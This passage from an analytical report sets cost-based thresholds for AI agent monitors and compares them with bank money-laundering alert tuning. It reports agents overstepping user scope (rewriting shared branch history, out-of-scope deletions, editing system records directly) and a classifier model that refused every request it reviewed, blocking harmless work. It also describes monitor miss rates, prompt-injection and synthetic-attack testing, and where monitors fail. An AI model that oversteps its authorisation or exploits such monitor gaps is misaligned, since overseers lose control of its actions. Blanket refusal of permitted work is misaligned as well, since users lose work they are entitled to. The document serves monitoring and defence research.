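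Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 agent tools into five classes of reversibility and replayed 1,209 harmless runs to see how often a gate based on those classes would require approval. It did so 1,904 times, slightly more than the 1,895 times under a simple rule that required approval before every write. The gate covered all 29 attack actions they could trace, compared with 18 for the simple rule, but the whole gain came from treating web page visits as possible leaks.

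The gate saved no approvals because it was based only on how bad an action could be, while the formula also needs the likelihood that the action is harmful. The classes are also open to dispute. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft labels, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, only 75 stayed the same.

Monitors can also confuse M with p. In *StepGuard* (2026), harmless uses of sensitive tools accounted for 43.6% of one guard's 307 false positives. A tool that can delete a database has a high M, which justifies a lower threshold. But a high M doesn't make a routine use of the tool more likely to be harmful, so a monitor that also raises its estimate of p counts the same danger twice.

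F can depend on the action too. *SentryBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents in public safety, gives each scenario its own costs for a missed emergency and for an unwarranted action. Wrongly stopping an agent from sending an ambulance could do more harm than most of the actions the monitor is meant to block.

Some users already vary the threshold by hand. Chad Kunsman, the Gusto engineer quoted by Vorwerck, leaves auto mode and checks each action personally when a session can change production infrastructure.

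### When there are too few reviewers

So far, F has included a reviewer's wages but not the limit on how many cases a reviewer can handle. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses this limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items that need review, L is the hours each item takes, and C is the hours reviewers have available. When V × L exceeds C, reviewers must skip some items or give each one less attention.

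Suppose a reviewer has six hours a day and each alert takes ten minutes. The reviewer can handle 36 alerts, but the monitor produces 100. It makes sense to rank the alerts by expected loss, p × M, and review the top 36. If the 37th alert has a 1% chance of a $10,000 loss, its expected loss is $100. Using a review slot on a weaker alert now costs $100 in lost protection instead of $10 in wages. With M at $10,000, the threshold for review rises from about 0.1% to about 1%.

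A second reviewer would cost $360 a day and handle the next 36 alerts. If those alerts have an average expected loss of $30, the reviewer would prevent up to $1,080 of harm a day and be worth hiring. A third reviewer would have only 28 alerts left to handle, and would be worth hiring if their average expected loss were above about $13. Each hire lowers the threshold, so the operator is choosing the threshold and the number of reviewers together.

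*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) derives a similar rule for people who check AI-written drafts. Under this rule, a reviewer checks a draft when its chance of containing an error exceeds θ/(κK). Here θ is the cost of the delay that an extra unit of review time causes for the rest of the queue, κ is how quickly review finds errors, and K is the cost of an error that escapes. When K is large, this threshold is close to F/(F + M), with the cost of a busy reviewer's time in place of F.

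The threshold for checking a draft rises as the review queue grows. In one of the paper's examples, risky drafts become more common, the queue grows, and the threshold rises from about 11% to 33%. The reviewer therefore lets more risk through, including drafts that would have been checked when the queue was shorter.

Reviewers also seem to do worse work when rushed. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. First-level bank analysts work under similar pressure. A former investigator told Redhead that the job was "like drinking from a fire hose" and that managers focused on volume.

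If tired reviewers approve almost anything, sending them more alerts could let more harm through. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated this with 125 agent actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. With a reviewer who could handle 25 cases reliably, sending every action for review let through 57% of the dangerous ones, while sending 64% of actions let through 42%. This result follows from Turan's assumption that reliability falls by two percentage points with each extra case, down to a floor of 20%. The simulation shows that more review can be harmful, but not how many alerts real reviewers could handle before that happens.

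An operator can also reduce reviewers' work instead of raising the threshold. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum load per reviewer and says a system that exceeds it should slow down, pause low-priority agents or add staff. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats the size of the review queue as part of the monitor's settings. Banks have less freedom to fit the number of alerts to their staff, as FinCEN's penalties show.

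A backlog at a bank usually leads to late or missed reports, but a backlog in reviewing agent actions keeps the agents waiting, which raises F for every action in the queue.

### Where the formula is unreliable

M is hard to estimate because a few disasters can account for most of the total harm. Suppose that 99% of harmful actions cost $100 and 1% cost $1 million. The average is about $10,000, as in the example above. But a team that had recorded 50 incidents would have a 60% chance of having seen no $1 million incident. In that case, it would put M at $100 and set its threshold at 2%, about 100 times too high.

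The formula also needs a calibrated score, so that about 1% of the actions scored at 1% are harmful. Language models' stated confidence can be poorly calibrated. When Zheng and colleagues asked small open models how confident they were in their own proposed actions, the average gap between confidence and results was about 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. Monitors may be better calibrated, but this is hard to check at such low probabilities. At a threshold of 0.02%, a team would need to label about 50,000 actions scored near that threshold to expect ten harmful ones.

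The labels are uncertain too. Turan had a language model judge the 125 actions while playing three reviewers. It called 87 of them safe as the pragmatic reviewer and only 45 as the cautious one.

A monitor like auto mode outputs only yes or no, so it has no score to compare with F/(F + M). Its operator can still check whether the blocks are worthwhile on average. In the example with 83 correct blocks and 4,000 false ones, about 2% of blocks are correct, which is 100 times the 0.02% threshold. Some of the least certain blocks may still do more harm than they prevent, which the average would not show.

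Finally, the formula treats each block as a separate event, but false blocks can lead users to switch the monitor off, as *Parallax* (2026) warns. A developer's agent might take 100,000 checked actions a year, ten of them harmful. At auto mode's miss rate and an M of $10,000, the monitor prevents about $83,000 of harm a year. If each false block adds a 1 in 1,000 chance that the developer turns the monitor off for a year, that block costs another $83 in lost protection. This raises F from $2 to $85 and the threshold from 0.02% to more than 0.8%.

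## How an agent monitor reduces false blocks, and what it misses

Anthropic limits auto mode's false blocks mainly by sending only some actions to the classifier and by having a second, slower check within the classifier review whatever the first one flags. Both measures cut false blocks sharply but let some harmful actions through. The remaining error rates depend heavily on how clearly the user has said what the agent may do.

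### Which actions the classifier checks

Anthropic sorts actions into three tiers. The classifier doesn't check the first tier, which covers read-only tools and anything the user's allow rules permit. Some of these rules are too broad to be safe. For example, a user who is tired of prompts may allow every Python command, but a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere. Auto mode disables such rules while it is on and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter. Anthropic warns that its list of risky rules will inevitably be incomplete.

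The second tier, edits inside the project folder, also skips the classifier, because a developer can review the changes through version control. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and the launch of helper agents.

Letting actions skip the classifier reduces false blocks, but the classifier can't catch any harmful actions that skip it.

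The classifier also sees only part of the session. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for its action. It also removes the output of the agent's tools so that hostile text in a file or web page can't reach the classifier. A separate check scans that output and warns the agent if it looks like a hijacking attempt. When Anthropic tried putting the explanations and outputs back, the classifier got worse at judging actions that overstepped the user's request. When it removed the user's messages along with the explanations and outputs, the classifier missed the fewest harmful actions of any combination tried, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

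Some false blocks occur because the classifier, by default, trusts only the code repository the user is working in. It can mistake an upload to the company's own storage server for a leak until someone lists that server as trusted.

### A quick check and a slower one

The classifier works in two stages. The first is quick, answers only yes or no, and leans towards blocking. If it doesn't flag an action, the action runs. Flagged actions go to a second stage, which reasons through the same material and makes the final decision. Only the last instruction differs between the stages, so the second can reuse most of the first's computation.

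In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for three sets of actions: 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real "overeager" actions in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

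The reasoning stage released about 810 of the roughly 850 harmless calls that the quick stage flagged, or 95%. It also released about 11% of the overeager actions that the quick stage had caught. An agent would reach auto mode's limit of 20 blocks after about 235 harmless actions on average with the quick stage alone, and after about 5,000 with both stages.

Whether the reasoning stage is worth adding depends on how common harmful actions are. Suppose again that a false block costs $2 and a missed harmful action costs $10,000. The reasoning stage then saves about $1,620 in false blocks per 10,000 actions. If one of those actions is harmful, the extra misses cost about $1,040 on average, which is less than the stage saves. If ten are harmful, the extra misses cost about $10,400, and the quick stage alone would be cheaper by this calculation. But in practice, few users would keep a monitor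 that wrongly stopped them every dozen actions.

The 17% miss rate corresponds to nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from very roughly 10% to 30%. The 0.4% is more precise, since about 40 blocks in 10,000 calls puts it between 0.3% and 0.5%. Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes harm that nobody noticed. If the classifier also tends to overlook what people overlook, the true miss rate is higher than 17%.

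In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent might overwrite the history of a shared branch, which the request doesn't cover. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Anthropic describes auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but arguably worse for anyone who carefully reviews every action.

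Anthropic gives no figure for how often the agent finds another route after a denial. The limits of three denials in a row or 20 in a session mainly guard against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user doesn't want. They also cap the time a user can lose to a misconfigured monitor before noticing it.

### What happens when the request is ambiguous

Auto mode does far worse when users are vague about what the agent may change. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., April 2026) reported the first independent test of auto mode. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 prompts for routine operations work, such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old branches. The prompts always make the user's goal clear, but leave open exactly what the agent should change, how far the effects may spread or how risky the step is. An answer key defines which targets the agent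 may touch.

The agents took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of those that went beyond the answer key (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). Part of the problem was the tier system, because the classifier never checks edits inside the project folder, and these made up about 37% of the actions. On tasks to clean up stored files, agents often edited the system's records directly when the expected command was unavailable, and auto mode missed 92.9% of the out-of-scope actions.

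The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it did evaluate. It blocked 29.7% of the out-of-scope actions and 31.9% of the authorised ones, so there is no sign that it could tell them apart.

Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and Anthropic's to differences in workload, and do not claim that either set is wrong. An error rate is an average over easy and hard cases, so the same monitor could produce both published figures on different workloads. Suppose a monitor wrongly blocks 0.1% of routine actions and 30% of ambiguous ones. Its false positive rate is 0.4% if 1% of actions are ambiguous, and 30% if all of them are.

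Miss rates vary for a similar reason. Someone had recognised each of Anthropic's 52 overeager actions as going too far. In AmPermBench, the text the classifier reads often contains no sign that an action goes too far.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) showed this in November with a rerun of the benchmark on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex and on a third agent, Qwen Code. On Claude Code, the monitor missed 54% of out-of-scope actions and wrongly blocked 37% of authorised ones. The figures were 93% and 10% on Codex, and 80% and 31% on Qwen Code. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the output of any earlier tool. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets. Under the answer key, the agent could delete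 only the user's own files, but nobody had told the agent or the monitor about that limit.

A careful human reviewer with the same text would have had to guess too. If the monitor blocked more such requests, it would also block more authorised actions, because they look the same. The only way to reduce both false blocks and misses is to give the monitor more information.

These figures can't be used to rank the three products. Each monitor judged its own agent's actions. Claude Code's monitor missed 13 of 24 actions, or 54%, but when Yang and colleagues ran the same actions through it twice more, it missed 10 and then 16. The Codex reviewer also checked commands inside the sandbox, which it doesn't do by default.

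The same versions did much better on banking and Slack tasks from another benchmark, where they wrongly blocked about 12%, 0.7% and 13% of authorised actions. Claude Code's rate there was a third of its rate on AmPermBench, but still about 30 times the rate Anthropic measured on its employees' traffic.

### Fewer misses, at an unknown cost

Anthropic has since tried to make the classifier miss fewer deliberate attacks. In a two-week pilot that Anthropic described in August 2026, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared the attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier against them, mainly by giving it more context. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those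 that the old one had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The gain on unseen attacks suggests that Anthropic did more than patch the examples it had received. However, the announcement gives no matching false positive figure, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from recognizing attacks better and how much from blocking more of everything. Blocking more calls can greatly increase false positives. In the March results, the quick stage alone missed far fewer overeager actions than the full classifier, but it blocked 21 times as many harmless calls.

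An accident in Yang and colleagues' tests shows even more clearly why the miss rate alone is not enough to judge a monitor. When they replaced Claude Code's classifier model with a stronger one, Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from ten in 24 to one. But the new model had refused to answer all 197 requests that reached the reasoning stage, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. False blocks on harmless actions from the banking and Slack tasks rose from 23 in 224 to 134.

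The changes made after the Apollo pilot could raise or lower the number of false blocks. The classifier now checks whether a repository is public or private before the agent sends code there, which should help it allow routine uploads and stop leaks. It also checks for unsaved work before the agent runs a command that could discard it. But Anthropic has also added "hard denies" for sending code or secrets outside the user's environment. The classifier is supposed to refuse these actions even when the user asks for them, so a user with a good reason to share a file must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

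The August announcement also reports a test of prompt injection, which uses text from a web page or other outside source to redirect the agent. The testing company Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This is good evidence that the whole system resists prompt injection but weak evidence that the monitor helps, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded with auto mode off, which left the monitor almost nothing to stop. Monitoring had a clearer effect in Codex, where the success rate was 19.03% with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the announcement, so the current rate may differ.

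### Giving the monitor more information

The simplest way to help a monitor is to state what the agent may do. Yang and colleagues added one sentence to each AmPermBench request to do this, then reran the monitors on the same actions. In one example, the added sentence allowed the agent to delete only a named user's files for a named component in the development environment.

| | Missed, original request | Missed, scope stated | Wrongly blocked, original request | Wrongly blocked, scope stated |
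|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell for every product, although the drop in Codex's false blocks could be due to chance. This is better than changing the threshold, which reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

The extra sentence helped the agents even more than it helped the monitors. When the three agents repeated the tasks from the start with the scope stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The share of Claude Code's tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94%.

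Real users would probably gain less, because Yang and colleagues wrote the sentences from the answer key, so each was complete and correct. A user would have to think of the restrictions in advance, and the researchers did not test incomplete or mistaken sentences. Stating the scope also didn't remove every miss. The Codex reviewer rates both how well the user authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run, it gave a low authorisation rating to 30 out-of-scope actions of medium risk and still approved 16 of them, usually because the effect seemed small or reversible. Under the cost rule, approving such actions makes sense only if the harm would be very minor. If an action is 90% likely to be unauthorised, the monitor should allow it only if the harm would be less than a ninth as bad as a false block.

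A stated scope is also of little use if the monitor can't identify the action's target. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in the output of an earlier search. In a test with nine models acting as the monitor, Yang and colleagues found that the miss rate for job cancellations stayed at about 60% when only the scope was stated. It fell to 4% when the monitor could also read earlier tool outputs. Anthropic hides those outputs from auto mode's classifier to protect it from hostile text, but this leads to errors of this kind. OpenAI's Auto-review, by contrast, reads tool outputs and can run its own read-only checks.

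Sometimes even the full conversation isn't enough to judge a command, because its effects depend on the code it runs. The same command to clear a project's temporary files might delete only those files in one folder but also delete the source code in another. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a monitor called Caper that runs the command in a sealed copy of the workspace before deciding whether to allow it. A program summarises what changed, and a language model compares the changes with the user's request. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves them. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

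Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 pairs of tasks. The request and command in each pair were identical, but the code behind the command was harmful in one task and harmless in the other. With Caper, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 62.7% for auto mode. Caper blocked one of the harmless tasks and auto mode blocked four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so the version Anthropic ships may perform differently.

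The better evidence comes from tests of Caper with parts removed. Without the summary of effects, the same language model blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks, compared with 1.0% with it. When the model had to predict the effects instead of observing them, harm fell just as much, but it still blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks. Predicted effects were therefore enough for the model to reduce harm, but it needed observed effects to stop blocking most of the harmless tasks.

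Running the command in the sealed copy adds only about half a second to each approved command, and the computing cost per task rises slightly, from $0.017 to $0.019. Caper's main limit is that it can't undo anything that leaves the sealed copy, so it has to cut off network access while the command runs. It wouldn't help with an email or a bank transfer. On a broader set of 682 tasks, it reduced harmful outcomes from 19.7% to 6.7%, but agents also completed fewer tasks safely than they did with no monitor (48.6% against 57.4%). Wu and colleagues add that an attacker who adapts to Caper might get past it, a possibility that neither of their benchmarks tests.

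### Monitors built from patterns, training and proofs

Other monitors from 2026 make their decisions in quite different ways, but their error rates depend on the workload just as much.

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, March 2026) describes a monitor that compares the text of each tool call with 22 patterns typical of known attacks and then with the operator's policies. The monitor can allow the call, block it or hold it for a person to decide. The check takes about 8 milliseconds, far less than a language model needs. In a test, the monitor stopped all 48 attacks and 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%).

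All six false positives were ordinary database queries that used "or" conditions, which also appear in a common type of attack. An agent that queries databases all day might therefore trigger the pattern repeatedly, while one that edits documents might never do so, so the 1.2% false positive rate wouldn't apply to either. An operator can fix the problem by adding an exception for the database tool, which is an advantage of patterns over a language model's judgement. The perfect score on attacks is weaker evidence, because the test drew on documented techniques and the patterns may miss new ones. Patterns can also produce many more false alarms than this. The pattern-based monitor in *StepShield* flagged 78% of clean runs.

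*StepGuard* describes a small language model trained to judge tool calls. After its initial training, the model wrongly flagged about 31% of safe examples and missed about 9% of unsafe ones. Further training gave more weight to whichever kind of example the model was getting wrong more often. This reduced wrong flags to about 22% but raised misses to about 14%. In a test with a working agent, the weighting raised the share of harmless tasks completed from 85.3% to 90.7%, while the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.9% to 1.2%.

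The researchers also sorted all 575 of the model's remaining errors by cause. Three causes accounted for 90% of the 307 false positives. The most common was routine use of sensitive tools. In another quarter, the agent had encountered something suspicious and handled it safely, and in a fifth, the model mistook clumsy work for dangerous work. The 268 misses were more evenly spread, with five causes each accounting for 16% to 20%. If other monitors are similar, a few well-chosen sets of training examples could remove many false positives, but reducing misses will require addressing several causes.

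The harm from *StepGuard*'s errors varied with the benchmark. On one, the agent completed about 90% of harmless tasks with or without the monitor. On another, which mixes harmless tasks with openly malicious ones, the monitor lowered completion from 70.9% to 52.8%.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks each call against rules instead of estimating whether the call is harmful. The rules are written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. A rule might require that an order belongs to the customer, or that the customer has confirmed this exact exchange. LeanGuard refuses a call if no rule permits it or if the evidence is missing. The researchers proved that it admits a call only when the rules permit it.

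In simulated customer service work, agents made at least 33 calls that the rules forbid without LeanGuard, and none with it. Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when LeanGuard only refused a call, and to 70.9% when it also told the agent which rule the call had broken and how to satisfy it. The drop to 70.9% is small enough to be due to chance.

The proof guarantees that LeanGuard follows its rules, but not that the rules are appropriate for the agent's tasks. Two of the rules were stricter than the company policy in the benchmark, and 164 of the 1,702 calls that LeanGuard stopped broke only those two. A second test, on prompt injection, used rules that let agents read records but not change them. These rules cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but they also cut the completion rate for harmless tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the telecoms part of the test, where harmless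 tasks rarely require changes, completion stayed at about 75%. The false blocks elsewhere came from rules that people had written, so a more accurate monitor would not have removed them.

LeanGuard's tests also provide some of the recovery data that Anthropic doesn't give. Agents met the missing requirement and completed the action after 5.5% of refusals without an explanation and 9.1% of refusals with one. These rates are low partly because many of the refused actions should never have run, and partly because the agents used small models. Even so, they are a reason not to assume that an agent can recover from every false block with a single retry. For 252 refusals caused by a wrong detail in the call, such as a refund to the wrong payment method, Sankar and colleagues used Lean to search for a permitted version. The search found one for 88 of them, typically within 2 milliseconds. They ran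 it after the sessions had ended, so it is unclear how much it would help a working agent.

### Wider use of both monitors

OpenAI reports different measures for Auto-review, so it is hard to compare directly with auto mode. OpenAI says the reviewer approves around 99% of the actions it checks, which means false blocks make up at most about 1% of those actions. It also says sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than with manual approval.

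To measure usability before the launch, OpenAI took actions that its employees had approved in March 2026 and counted how many the reviewer would also have approved. This measures how often the reviewer would interrupt employees but not how often it is right, since people who approve nearly every prompt will have approved some actions they should have refused. To test safety, OpenAI relied on existing and synthetic tests because its own traffic contained too few dangerous actions.

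Auto mode now reaches many more people than it did when Anthropic measured it. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is now the default on every plan for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, which start with manual approval if auto mode isn't available. In October, Anthropic said auto mode would also become the default in most other Claude apps on individual and team plans.

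The 0.4% false positive rate comes from Anthropic employees who had chosen to use auto mode. People who receive it by default may write vaguer requests, and many won't have specified which servers their company trusts. Both would lead to more false blocks, so a company that adopts auto mode should measure the rate on its own traffic before relying on Anthropic's figure.

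## How banks tune and test alert thresholds

To tune an alert threshold, banks apply the rule to past transactions, have analysts review cases above and below a proposed threshold, and adjust the threshold if the results justify it. The cases below the threshold matter most, because without them a bank learns almost nothing about what the rule misses.

### From a scenario to a threshold

Banks start with a detection scenario, which describes how a launderer might behave. *Threshold tuning of transaction monitoring models* (Vis, 2022) presents a method, developed with staff at the Dutch bank Rabobank, that separates the scenario from the rules that detect it and the thresholds within each rule. For structuring, one rule might flag customers who repeatedly send money to a high-risk country, and another might flag customers who receive it. Each rule needs thresholds for amount, frequency and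 period. If the period is seven days, a launderer who waits eight days escapes the rule, however large the sum.

Banks choose their scenarios with little outside help, and one specialist told Redhead that the process can feel like "a shot in the dark". Banks draw on their own risk assessments, previous systems and occasional published material about criminal methods, but the police rarely tell them what to look for.

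The bank then splits its customers into segments, because $30,000 in cash over 15 days is ordinary for a market trader but unusual for a student. *10 Principles for Better Transaction Monitoring* adds that the base rate differs between groups, so the same rule produces a much higher share of true alerts in some segments than in others.

A bank does better to base each segment's first threshold on the spread of past totals in that segment and a trial sample of cases. Flagging a fixed percentage of the most active customers, or as many as the staff can review, is easiest, but SAS's *3 techniques to improve AML transaction monitoring strategies* (2021) warns that regulators don't favour such shortcuts. Vis considers a bad first threshold more dangerous than an old one that needs adjusting, because nobody yet knows what a new rule misses.

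According to Protiviti's *Tuning suspicious transaction monitoring scenarios combining AML expertise and data*, the bank then tries different threshold values in a separate tuning environment, and staff compare the resulting alerts with known warning signs and past suspicious activity reports (SARs). Analysts review a sample of cases above the threshold to see how much work the rule wastes, and a sample below it to see what the rule misses. The bank compares the share of reviewed cases that lead to a SAR, called the yield, on each side of the threshold.

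Testing every threshold would take too many reviews. Vis compared five search strategies on synthetic data and recommends bisection, which tests the middle of the range first and then the middle of whichever half remains. With 20 candidate thresholds, bisection needs at most five tests. At 264 cases per test, one of the sample sizes Vis used, that is at most 1,320 reviews, compared with 5,280 for testing all 20. Vis calls for trials on real transactions before banks rely on this result.

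Finally, the bank records its reasons for the threshold, and someone who did not choose it checks the work. The check needs to be independent because the people who review alerts benefit from a higher threshold. The OCC's earlier *Model Risk Management* booklet warned that users are less likely to challenge a result that gives them an advantage. It also advised banks to run the original and adjusted versions of a model side by side and compare both with actual outcomes.

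The OCC, which supervises national banks in the US, withdrew that booklet in April 2026. Its replacement, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), is not enforceable and does not cover simple fixed rules, generative AI or agentic AI. It also puts less weight on who does the checking. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) points out that the quality of validation now depends on "rigor and effectiveness" instead of organisational structure. I think the older warning still holds despite these changes.

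Banks usually repeat the exercise every three to twelve months. Specialists told Redhead the technical work takes up to a month, but getting approval for a change can take two or three months. But Singapore's regulator found that many institutions had no schedule for reviewing their settings, and one software specialist regularly met mid-sized firms that had assumed the "factory settings" were enough.

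### When to lower the line

In a hypothetical example, a bank flags any customer who deposits $30,000 or more in cash over 15 days. Analysts have already reviewed every alert from the past quarter, so testing the threshold requires new reviews only of customers below it.

| Segment and 15-day cash total | Cases | Reviewed | Led to a SAR | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, $30,000 or more (alerts) | 400 | 400 | 32 | 8% |
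| Personal, $25,000 to $30,000 | 300 | 150 | 9 | 6% |
| Personal, $20,000 to $25,000 | 600 | 150 | 2 | 1.3% |
| Cash businesses, $30,000 to $40,000 (alerts) | 900 | 900 | 4 | 0.4% |

Suppose a review costs $50 and the bank would pay up to $2,000 to avoid missing a reportable case. A review is then worthwhile if the case has more than a 2.5% chance of leading to a SAR. (The bank pays for the review whether or not the alert is true, so the break-even point is the review cost divided by the cost of a miss.)

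The yield just below the personal line is 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.8% to 11%. Even the low end is above 2.5%, so the bank should lower the line to $25,000. That would add 300 alerts and about 18 reports a quarter. The next band down produced two reports in 150 cases, a yield of 1.3%. That result is compatible with anything from about 0.2% to 4.7%, so the bank would need a larger sample to tell whether the yield is above 2.5%.

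For cash businesses, the bank should raise the threshold to $40,000. This would eliminate 900 reviews but lose about four reports. Together, the two changes would produce 600 fewer alerts and about 14 more reports.

But the false discovery rate for personal customers would rise from 92% to 93%. A manager who judged the change by that figure would reject it, even though it would find over 50% more reportable cases among these customers.

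Scaling up the sample's two lower bands gives about 26 reportable cases between $20,000 and $30,000, compared with 32 above the old $30,000 threshold. That threshold therefore missed roughly 45% of the reportable cases above $20,000, and nobody has checked for cases below $20,000.

Whether a threshold passes depends on the risk tolerance level the bank sets beforehand. Vis defines this as the largest share of missed cases the bank will accept in its below-the-line sample, at a chosen level of confidence. One of the thesis's illustrations uses 20%. At that level, the personal threshold would pass and the bank would leave it at $30,000.

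The test result also depends on which customers the bank samples. If 100,000 personal customers fall below the threshold, 26 missed cases are only 0.026% of them. A sample from the whole group would probably contain none, so almost any threshold would pass. Sampling customers just below the threshold avoids this problem, because they are the ones a small change in the threshold would affect.

### Misses that never reach the records

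Without its below-threshold sample, the bank in the example would have had records of only its 1,300 alerts, of which 1,264 led to nothing. It could have used those records to justify raising a threshold but not lowering one, because they would not have included any launderers who stayed below it. A bank that tunes on alerts alone will therefore report fewer false positives but miss more laundering without knowing it. A bank can also abandon its below-threshold tests, as U.S. Bank did.

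Banks have little outside information with which to correct this. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* notes that they generally receive little feedback on the reports they file. A simulation can show how much crime goes unrecorded, because its designer knows which payments are criminal. In *KONTOGRAPH*'s simulation (2026), only 14.5% of criminal payments received a confirmed label, and evasive versions of a scheme were labelled about half as often as standard ones. A model that found every labelled payment would score perfectly against those labels but might still miss most of the crime. The 14.5% reflects the simulation's design and may not match any real bank, but real data probably has the same bias towards obvious schemes.

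A bank can partly check what its automated system misses by using cases that reach it by another route. Redhead's interviewees estimated that 50% to 60% of alerts raised by branch and other front-office staff lead to a report, compared with 2% to 10% of automated alerts. The bank could look up each customer reported by staff or named in a police order and see whether the system had flagged that customer too. This would give a rough miss rate that doesn't depend on the system's own alerts, although launderers who make a cashier suspicious are probably not typical.

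### Sampling the actions that an agent monitor allowed

Operators of agent monitors also hear complaints from developers about false blocks, but they may not notice for months that a monitor allowed a harmful action. They can look for these misses by reviewing a random sample of allowed actions, but when harm is rare, the sample must be very large to be likely to include any.

If a share r of allowed actions is harmful, the probability that n randomly chosen ones include no harm is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. If reviewers find no harm in 3,000 randomly chosen actions, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 allowed actions are harmful. Vis uses a two-sided interval, which gives about 3.7/n, but 3/n is the right figure when only the upper limit matters.

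A limit of 1 in 1,000 is of little use if only 1 proposed action in 10,000 is harmful. To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, reviewers would have to check 30,000 actions and find none harmful, which would take 1,000 hours at two minutes each. Even that result would only just rule out a monitor that catches nothing. At auto mode's published miss rate of 17%, about 1 allowed action in 59,000 would be harmful. Confirming a rate that low would take about 176,000 reviews with no harmful actions found, or nearly 5,900 hours.

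The banks' method takes less work because reviewers concentrate on the cases nearest the threshold. For a monitor that produces a score, those are the actions that scored just under it. Auto mode gives only a yes or no, so reviewers could instead check the actions that its quick stage flagged and its reasoning stage released, since those came closest to being blocked.

The table applies Anthropic's published error rates to a million actions, assuming that 1 in 1,000 is harmful. The miss rates come from only 52 actions, so the counts are rough.

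| Allowed actions | Number | Harmful | Harmful actions expected in 2,500 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, then released | 81,000 | 104 | 3.2 |
| Never flagged | 914,000 | 66 | 0.2 |
| All allowed actions | 995,000 | 170 | 0.4 |

Reviewing 2,500 released actions would find about three harmful ones, over seven times as many as reviewing a random sample of the same size. An operator would need access to the first stage's verdicts to do this.

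To estimate total misses, the operator has to scale up each group's sample separately. Three harmful actions in a sample of 2,500 released ones would imply about 97 in the whole group, with a 95% range of roughly 20 to 280. Averaging the two groups' samples without weighting them would greatly overstate the overall rate, because reviewers deliberately looked where harm was more common.

The operator should still review some actions at random, perhaps another 500. If reviewers found no misses, the miss rate could still be as high as 3/500, or 0.6%, which would mean thousands of misses. But the sample would very probably expose a common failure. If one type of harm made up 1% of allowed actions, 500 reviews would have a 99% chance of including at least one example. Sampling near the threshold could miss such a failure if the monitor gave those actions low scores. It would also miss actions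 that never reach the classifier, such as auto mode's edits inside the project folder, so the operator should take a separate random sample of these.

Reviewers need more information than the monitor had, or they will repeat its mistakes on ambiguous requests. A reviewer who can ask the user or inspect the damage has an advantage over both the monitor and a bank's analyst.

Testers can also measure misses by planting actions they know are harmful. If a monitor catches all of 60 planted actions, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that its miss rate for that kind of harm is below 5%. Some banks have begun to experiment with artificial laundering patterns for the same purpose, according to Redhead. But planted tests only cover harm that someone has thought of, so they can't replace a review of real actions.

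### Whether machine learning ranks alerts better

Moving a threshold trades false positives against misses, whereas a better score can reduce both. Many banks have therefore tried using machine learning to rank their alerts. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* distinguishes between reviewing the highest-scoring alerts first and removing the lowest-scoring ones. If a true alert is scored too low, the first approach delays its review, while the second can miss it entirely.

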